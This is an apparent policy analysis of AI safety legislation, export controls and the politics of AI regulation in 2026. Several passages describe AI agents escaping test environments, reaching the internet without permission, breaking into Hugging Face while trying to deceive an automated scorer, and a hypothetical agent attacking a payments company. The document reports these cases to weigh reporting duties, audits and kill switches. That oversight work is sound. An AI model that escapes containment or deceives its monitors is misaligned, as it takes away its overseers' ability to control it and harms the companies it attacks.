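Large developers must also publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must describe how they secure unreleased weights, respond to incidents and handle models that might circumvent oversight inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the laws set almost no minimum standard for the plan, so a developer can comply by following a weak one.

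The public will learn little from the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. A developer that has an accident can therefore still choose when to tell the public, unless the victim discloses it first.

### European and Chinese texts

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with it. The code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

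The code requires developers to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for any of them, so it can cover smaller events than the American laws do, but it also leaves developers and regulators more to argue about.

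The code's security rules address both fears. Signatories must protect a model's weights against outside attackers and insiders, and the code treats a model that tries to copy out its own weights as a kind of insider. The code specifically mentions non-state attackers and lets each developer decide which others to expect. A developer could therefore comply without claiming that it can keep out a major intelligence service.

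In China, the clearest official statement about loss of control is in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024. It warns that future AI systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and compete with people for control. A second version from September 2025, also non-binding, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

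The 2024 framework also treats foreign states as a danger, because their export restrictions could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Chinese officials have put the fear of loss of control into guidance, while the country's binding rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, deal mostly with what those services produce. For example, providers must prevent content that incites subversion or endangers national security.

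### Export controls on chips

American export controls on AI chips are the binding regulations that most directly address the fear of hostile foreign use. When the Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022, it cited China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses.

Since 2023 the main test has been a chip's "total processing performance". Officials multiply the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. A company generally needs a licence to sell China a chip that scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

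Companies can design products to stay below a clear threshold. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia soon sold China the A800, which exchanged data more slowly but was otherwise much like its restricted A100. A year later Commerce dropped the speed condition and restricted the A800 too.

The government can also change how it treats applications without changing the threshold. In January 2026 Commerce stopped presuming that it would refuse sales to China of chips scoring below 21,000 and began considering them case by case, subject to conditions such as independent testing in the United States. These chips include the H200, which has the same score as the H100.

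Wilfully breaking export-control law can lead to 20 years in prison, while SB 53 provides only civil penalties. Congress wrote the export penalties for all sensitive goods, from missile parts to machine tools, and the same penalties apply to the chip rules, so the gap does not prove that lawmakers fear China more than rogue AI agents.

### What the federal proposals would add

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the state laws but adds help with cyber weapons. Unlike the state laws, it would also require developers to report any theft of weights and any loss of control, even if no one was killed or injured, although it does not define "loss of control".

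Its strongest power is an emergency order that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply to everyone or only to certain users, so it could stop a runaway agent or deny suspected spies access. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

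The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bill under which licensed outside organisations would continuously assess the largest developers. If an organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is almost entirely about loss of control. It would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company without the required switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one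 that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million, Roll Call reported. A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI disclosed it. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to OpenAI's disclosure, which may have helped the bill get attention but did not inspire that draft.

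The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the strictest of these bills. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Its other test is whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Both tests concern what a system could do, so the ban would apply before any harm occurred.

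Senator Maria Cantwell's plan is a framework without the legal wording of a bill. According to Crowell & Moring, she wants developers to report four kinds of events, even if nobody has been hurt: when they lose control of an agent, when a model shows dangerous hacking abilities, when an important safeguard fails, and when AI systems design more capable successors in an unsafe way.

Another bill would use export controls, a tool used against foreign rivals, to address loss of control. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a plan to restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws against AI's existential risks. The restrictions could therefore also apply to allies with weak AI laws.

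| Fear | Duty | In law | In bills and other proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Ability to shut a model down | Not required by the three state laws | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Loss of control | Independent audits | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | FRONTIER Act, Cantwell's framework |
| Loss of control | Incident reporting | California SB 53, EU AI Act; New York and Illinois from 2027 | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act, Cantwell's framework |
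| Hostile foreign use | Security for model weights | EU AI Act; state laws require a published plan | FRONTIER Act, with minimum requirements for the plan |
| Hostile foreign use | Safeguards against weapons use | EU AI Act; state laws require a published plan | FRONTIER Act, with outside assessment |
| Hostile foreign use | Export controls | US rules on advanced chips | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill, for a different purpose |

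The table lists each duty under the fear it mainly addresses, but several address both. Auditing a developer's security, for example, makes it harder for spies to steal a model and for the model to escape.

### A $200 million intrusion

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a payments company and disables its systems. Engineers stop the agent within a day, and nobody is hurt, but repairs and lost business cost $200 million.

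Under California's SB 53, the agent's conduct matches two parts of the definition of catastrophic risk, because the agent carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded its developer's control. But the damage was $200 million, below the law's $1 billion threshold, and the loss of control injured no one. The developer would therefore probably not have to report the incident, though it might if the agent had deceived it to avoid monitoring. A regulator could also argue that the attack might easily have caused more than $1 billion in damage, since the definition covers the risk of such damage.

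The result would be the same under New York's RAISE Act. A fall in the victim's share price would not change it, because neither law counts lost share value as property damage. If the developer did have to report the incident, it would have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could order a shutdown in a case like this. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the bill's triggers include loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The intrusion would meet both triggers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the loss of control, but the secretary could issue an emergency order only if a catastrophe still threatened.

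If foreign spies directed the model through the same attack and approved each step, the victim would lose just as much. But the model would not have evaded anyone's control, and it would be doing what its users intended. The state laws would be even less likely to require a report, and the Kill Switch Act's damage test might not apply either.

### Whether the clauses give the executive too much power

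The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that officials could use vague safety powers against companies they dislike or models whose answers offend them. It cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. To prevent abuse, it wants Congress to name one responsible agency, set a numerical threshold for catastrophe and require the government to prove its case to a judge before shutting down a model. Cato generally favours light regulation, but supporters of strict rules have just as much reason to worry about who enforces them.

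The FRONTIER Act would meet some of these demands. It names the Commerce Department, sets the threshold at more than 50 people or $1 billion, and makes the secretary justify an order at a hearing, though the department itself would hold that hearing.

The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning the developer if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order could then last 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made new findings. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never rule on whether the facts had justified it. The government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days, and a provisional order that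 short could easily end without ordinary court review.

Numerical thresholds also solve less of the problem than Cato suggests, because they specify how large a catastrophe must be but not how likely. The bill requires a "foreseeable and material" risk that is "present or impending", and experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from below 0.01% to more than 99%. One secretary could sincerely find an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage where another saw almost none. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave even more room for dispute, because its definition compares a system with people over an unspecified range of tasks.

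Court approval would be a better safeguard, though Cato concedes that strict protections could slow the government's response to a safety incident. Congress could let an order take effect immediately but lapse within a few days unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could still stop a dangerous agent, but they would have to justify the order soon enough for a judge's review to matter.

In another respect, the FRONTIER Act would reduce executive power, because its emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to repeat the Fable 5 controls on that ground would have to follow the bill's procedure, though they might avoid it by citing a lesser danger to national security and using export powers again.

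### Which duties would have prevented known incidents

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It requires large developers to plan for models that circumvent oversight during internal use, but it does not specify how to contain them.

Faster incident reporting to the state would not have helped once the attack began. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after a monitoring tool flagged the agents, well within California's 15-day limit. It is unclear whether the law required a report. Nobody was injured, and the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automated scorer they had imagined. California would have to argue that fooling the scorer counted as subverting OpenAI's monitoring and showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

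A duty to report loss of control even when no one is hurt might have helped earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act by a self-described non-lawyer, reads the bill as requiring a report whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. If that reading is right and the bill had been in force, federal officials would have known about the problem more than a month before the attack. They would still have needed the expertise to recognize its importance, which OpenAI's own staff had missed, and the will to press the company to stop testing.

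A kill switch would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop its agents and began doing so once it understood what they were doing. In June, its staff had received an alert but let the test continue. Better monitoring and a rule about who must halt a test after an alert would have addressed the failure more directly.

Independent audits are more likely to prevent such cases if the auditors examine the test environment. Such auditors might have noticed that many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential, or that Anthropic's testers had given an invented target a real company's web address. An audit that only checks whether a company followed its published plan could easily miss both. Illinois requires the auditor to assess internal controls, which is broader, but only once a year.

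Liability could give developers a reason to fix weaknesses that no rule mentions. Cato argues that companies are liable for harm their employees cause at work but probably not for similar harm caused by AI agents they use internally. Trahan's CLAIM Act, a discussion draft, would let victims sue developers when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it, according to the National Law Review. The prospect of paying Hugging Face's costs might have made OpenAI more careful, though a company that did not know its agents were cooperating could still have underestimated the danger.

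The duties aimed at foreign states would have done little against the GTG-1002 spying campaign. The spies used Claude through Anthropic's own service, so they didn't need smuggled chips or stolen weights. Stricter customer checks might have slowed them, but a state can supply false identities and use other people's accounts. Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught the campaign, so a legal duty to monitor for misuse would have helped only if it had made the company look sooner or more closely.

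Rules on securing weights do not cover the mass copying of American models, because the weights never leave the developer. Checks on customers would be more useful, since the copying relied on thousands of fake accounts. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to later models trained on a restricted model's answers, but a laboratory in Beijing could ignore it.

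## Other causes: rivalry with China, company interests and local grievances

Lawmakers who vote on AI legislation may be thinking more about beating China, helping or restraining particular companies, or pleasing voters who are angry about electricity bills than about runaway models or foreign spies. Any of these motives could lead lawmakers to pass rules even if they have little fear of AI, or to block rules that frightened people want.

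### One rival, two conclusions

People who want strict AI rules and people who want few often agree that it is important to beat China in AI, but they disagree about what would make America and its allies lose. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that when Amodei visited Washington in December 2025 to repair Anthropic's relations with the White House, the two sides agreed on the importance of America and its allies winning the AI race.

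| Step | Case for restricting and securing AI | Case against slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | China would use advanced AI against the United States | The same |
| What decides the race | Whether China gets American chips and models | How fast American companies build |
| Main danger | China buys, copies or steals what it cannot make | Rules hold American companies back while Chinese ones carry on |
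| Policy | Export controls, security for model weights, checks on customers | Few rules, and one national standard instead of state laws |

The arguments differ over why American companies are ahead of China in AI, which is largely a question of fact. If China is behind mainly because it lacks chips, a law that makes an American company publish a safety plan would barely reduce that lead. But if American companies lead only because they move faster, any law that delays them is dangerous, however useful it might be at home.

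A government can also act on both arguments at once. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in five countries. Days later Trump spoke against AI regulation at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out strict American laws as well as international ones, while the second would rule out only international ones.

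### Using China to argue against state laws

The administration has used the argument about speed mainly against state laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against them, complaining that companies might need "50 different approvals from 50 different states". "All you need is one hostile actor," he added, apparently meaning an American state government (TRT World, *Trump signs executive order to curb state AI laws*). The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would endanger the country's lead over China (Jacobs, 2025, *Trump's executive order seeks to centralize AI regulation at the federal level*).

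The order cannot cancel a state law, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States that kept onerous laws could lose access to about $21 billion in unspent broadband money. By June, states were still increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

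In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which the order could not do. Its framework, summarised in National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), justifies the ban by the implications for foreign policy and national security. States could keep their laws protecting children and consumers, and their zoning powers over data centres. Two days earlier Senator Marsha Blackburn had introduced a draft that would pre-empt state laws on managing catastrophic risk, the subject of California's SB 53.

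Concern about speed cannot easily explain the exceptions, because fifty different child-safety laws would burden a chatbot company too, and a local ban on data centres could delay it more than a reporting duty would. Children's safety and local control over building are popular causes, so political risk seems to have shaped the policy along with rivalry.

Some politicians who are just as hostile to China reject the administration's conclusion. Senator Josh Hawley, a Trump ally, called an attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill "terrible". Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, argued that the real risk was filling China's data centres with American chips that China could not make, rather than one state law for the largest companies. He added that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve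 companies under Chinese control.

Neither side has shown how much a safety law slows a developer. Publishing a safety plan, as SB 53 requires, probably delays a model very little, while a six-month pause in training would delay it by about six months. The argument about rivalry with China is therefore much stronger against a pause than against incident reporting, though opponents of regulation use it against both.

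People's statements about China are also weak evidence of their motives. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* presents export controls and transparency standards for developers as steps towards "securing American AI leadership". Even a company that wanted transparency purely for safety would have good reason to make that case to this White House.

The argument seems to persuade officials more than voters. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes, who concluded after the November elections that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where her party needed it to. She is only one lobbyist explaining a defeat, but her view fits the polls in which most Americans put safety ahead of keeping the lead in AI.

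### Talks with the rival

In late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House named the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording".

Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suggested the US-China talks on AI could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. These topics are close to the two fears that drive American debate, but with terrorists and criminals in place of a hostile state. Each government regards the other as a danger, so they could more easily agree to discuss threats from non-state groups. In November Bessent added that he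 expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Rivalry between the United States and China could create a new reason to make AI companies report serious incidents, a rule that people usually justify by the risk of losing control of AI. The two countries plan to set up a channel for communicating about such incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. But he pointed out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be. The United States has no such federal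 requirement. If an American company's agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, the president would need to know quickly to convince Beijing that it was not an attack.

There is little sign of this yet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and that China was threatening to retaliate against the new chip rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

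### The charge that fear is a business strategy

In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature" in a post, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, adds that Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

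A large company could plausibly gain from a law it complained about, because compliance can take a much larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue. Suppose a law requires a compliance team that costs $5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, so the team would cost it less than 0.1% of revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would have to spend half of it on the team.

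Clark called the accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He slightly overstated the exemption, since the law gives smaller developers of frontier models some duties too. But very few start-ups can afford to train such a model, so the claim that SB 53 protects Anthropic from start-ups is weak.

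A narrower version of the charge is still plausible. Anthropic had already published safety policies voluntarily, so a law requiring its large rivals to do the same costs them more than it costs Anthropic. The company could sincerely fear AI and still notice this advantage. But it has also supported limits on sales to China that cost it money. If it was trying to capture the federal government, it had little success, since the administration forced its newest models offline in June 2026.

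Sacks's side also has interests, because investors in start-ups can gain from light rules, just as large developers can gain from strict ones. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and so is Marc Andreessen, who called a patchwork of state laws "a startup killer".

### What the campaign money shows

In the 2026 elections, the leading AI companies' money went to opposing sides, which suggests they were not using fear as a joint strategy. Two networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI policy. The figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

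| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Main donors | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, about half of the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Brockman is the president of OpenAI, one of the companies that could most easily afford to comply. Under the capture theory, he should favour strict rules, but he helped pay for the campaign against them. He later withdrew a planned donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

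Anthropic's donations also make it harder to treat safety advocacy as a purely public demand, because a large part of the money behind pro-regulation candidates came from a company that the rules would bind. The money does not make the candidates insincere, and several had wanted AI rules for years, but it paid for bigger campaigns than they could probably have afforded otherwise.

The groups' success rates are weak evidence of what voters wanted. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

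Leading the Future's most prominent victory came in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the state's RAISE Act. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money can hardly be the whole reason he lost. In South Carolina, committees allied with the industry spent $4.8 million on the losing Republican Senate candidate, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

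Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two networks' advertisements also largely avoided AI, so voters who saw them were not choosing between strict and light rules. Public First would have had good reason to talk about rogue agents if it had expected that fear to win votes. A newer group, Guardrails Alliance, did attack candidates over AI. It spent more than $1 million against two of them and both lost, but two races are too few to show that the message worked.

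Donors also cannot be sure that the candidates they fund will support their positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, another of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails".

Company money may be more effective at blocking laws than at electing candidates. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed to the Senate's 60-vote rule, which lets 41 senators block a bill. Lobbying reports show only part of this influence, because companies must list the issues they lobbied on but not which side they took. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without naming its donors.

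### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. They chose new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects.

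These results were less drastic than headlines suggested. The votes were local, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) identifies only about six localities that banned construction outright, although it reports that all ten states voted for bans. Many measures only capped a data centre's electricity use, often at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

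The number of voters was also small. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) counts 265,967 votes on local moratoriums, about as many as in a single congressional district, with 77% for restrictions. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they tended to come from places where residents were already angry. But exit polls found that most voters nationwide opposed a data centre in their own community, so opposition is not limited to those places.

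This anger has little to do with either of the two fears. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Campaigners elsewhere objected to pollution or to having no say in what companies built near them. A limit of 25 megawatts does not restrict what the computers inside are used for, so it could rule out a large centre that streams films and allow a small one that runs a dangerous hacking agent.

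According to a campaign group cited by Mother Jones, technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by roughly 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but if the figure is roughly right, company money had little effect where voters were angry and could decide the question themselves. Opponents of AI rules are much more likely to succeed in Congress, where leaders can refuse to hold a vote.

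### Whether these grievances help safety rules

Anger about data centres could bring new supporters to AI safety. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Some politicians combine the causes. In Michigan, the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed linked AI to jobs and affordability, and proposed a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. Slade and colleagues, who work for an advocacy group hostile to the data-centre boom, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who backed a federal moratorium on data centres. This would limit the computing power available for AI, as many people who fear superintelligence want.

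But politicians can answer most local complaints without regulating AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new connections of data centres to the electricity grid during an energy audit. A company could also pay for its own power plant, which would leave voters who care only about their bills with little reason to object. The White House framework's exception for local zoning makes it easy to deal with local complaints separately from AI regulation.

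Local bans could work against the other goals. After the elections, Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, according to the Cato Institute, which opposes a national ban. The bans may not have caused that decision. But if more of the advanced chips end up abroad, American officials will find it harder to control who uses them. Chinese developers have reportedly already rented computing power in Malaysia, among other countries.

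Worries about jobs have a similar mixed effect. In the message experiments, they attracted more people than talk of extinction did, and a candidate can use them to make AI a campaign issue. However, someone afraid of losing work to AI may want retraining or higher taxes on AI companies, and auditing a model's hacking skills does not address that fear. Annie Andrews, who defeated Darline Graham in South Carolina, also campaigned on technology, but her proposals included online protection for children and phone-free schools.

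### Telling these causes apart from fear

Researchers could separate these causes from fear by looking for cases where they lead to different results.

| Possible cause | Finding that would favour it over fear |
|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | American officials accept a safety rule once China adopts an equivalent one |
| Company interests | A company supports safety rules that burden its rivals and opposes equally protective ones that burden itself |
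| Local grievances | People near proposed data centres support safety rules far more than similar people elsewhere |

The third finding would be easiest to look for, because pollsters could compare neighbouring counties with and without a proposed data centre. For companies, internal documents would reveal more than public statements. Congress may obtain some, since Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas. The test for rivalry depends on what Beijing does, although the dialogue could give officials a chance to propose matching rules.

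The causes also reinforce one another. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. If he is right, anger about data centres could win votes for a bill motivated by worry about rogue agents. Its sponsors could then present it to Republicans as protection against China.

Scott Wiener's career shows how such forces can combine. Anthropic supported his SB 53, and Public First later gave $3 million to a committee that backed his campaign for Congress. He won a seat in a year when voters were turning against the technology industry. Public First's campaign and the 2026 votes on data centres may have made him more powerful, but they cannot explain why he began working on AI safety bills, because he had been doing so since 2023, long before either.
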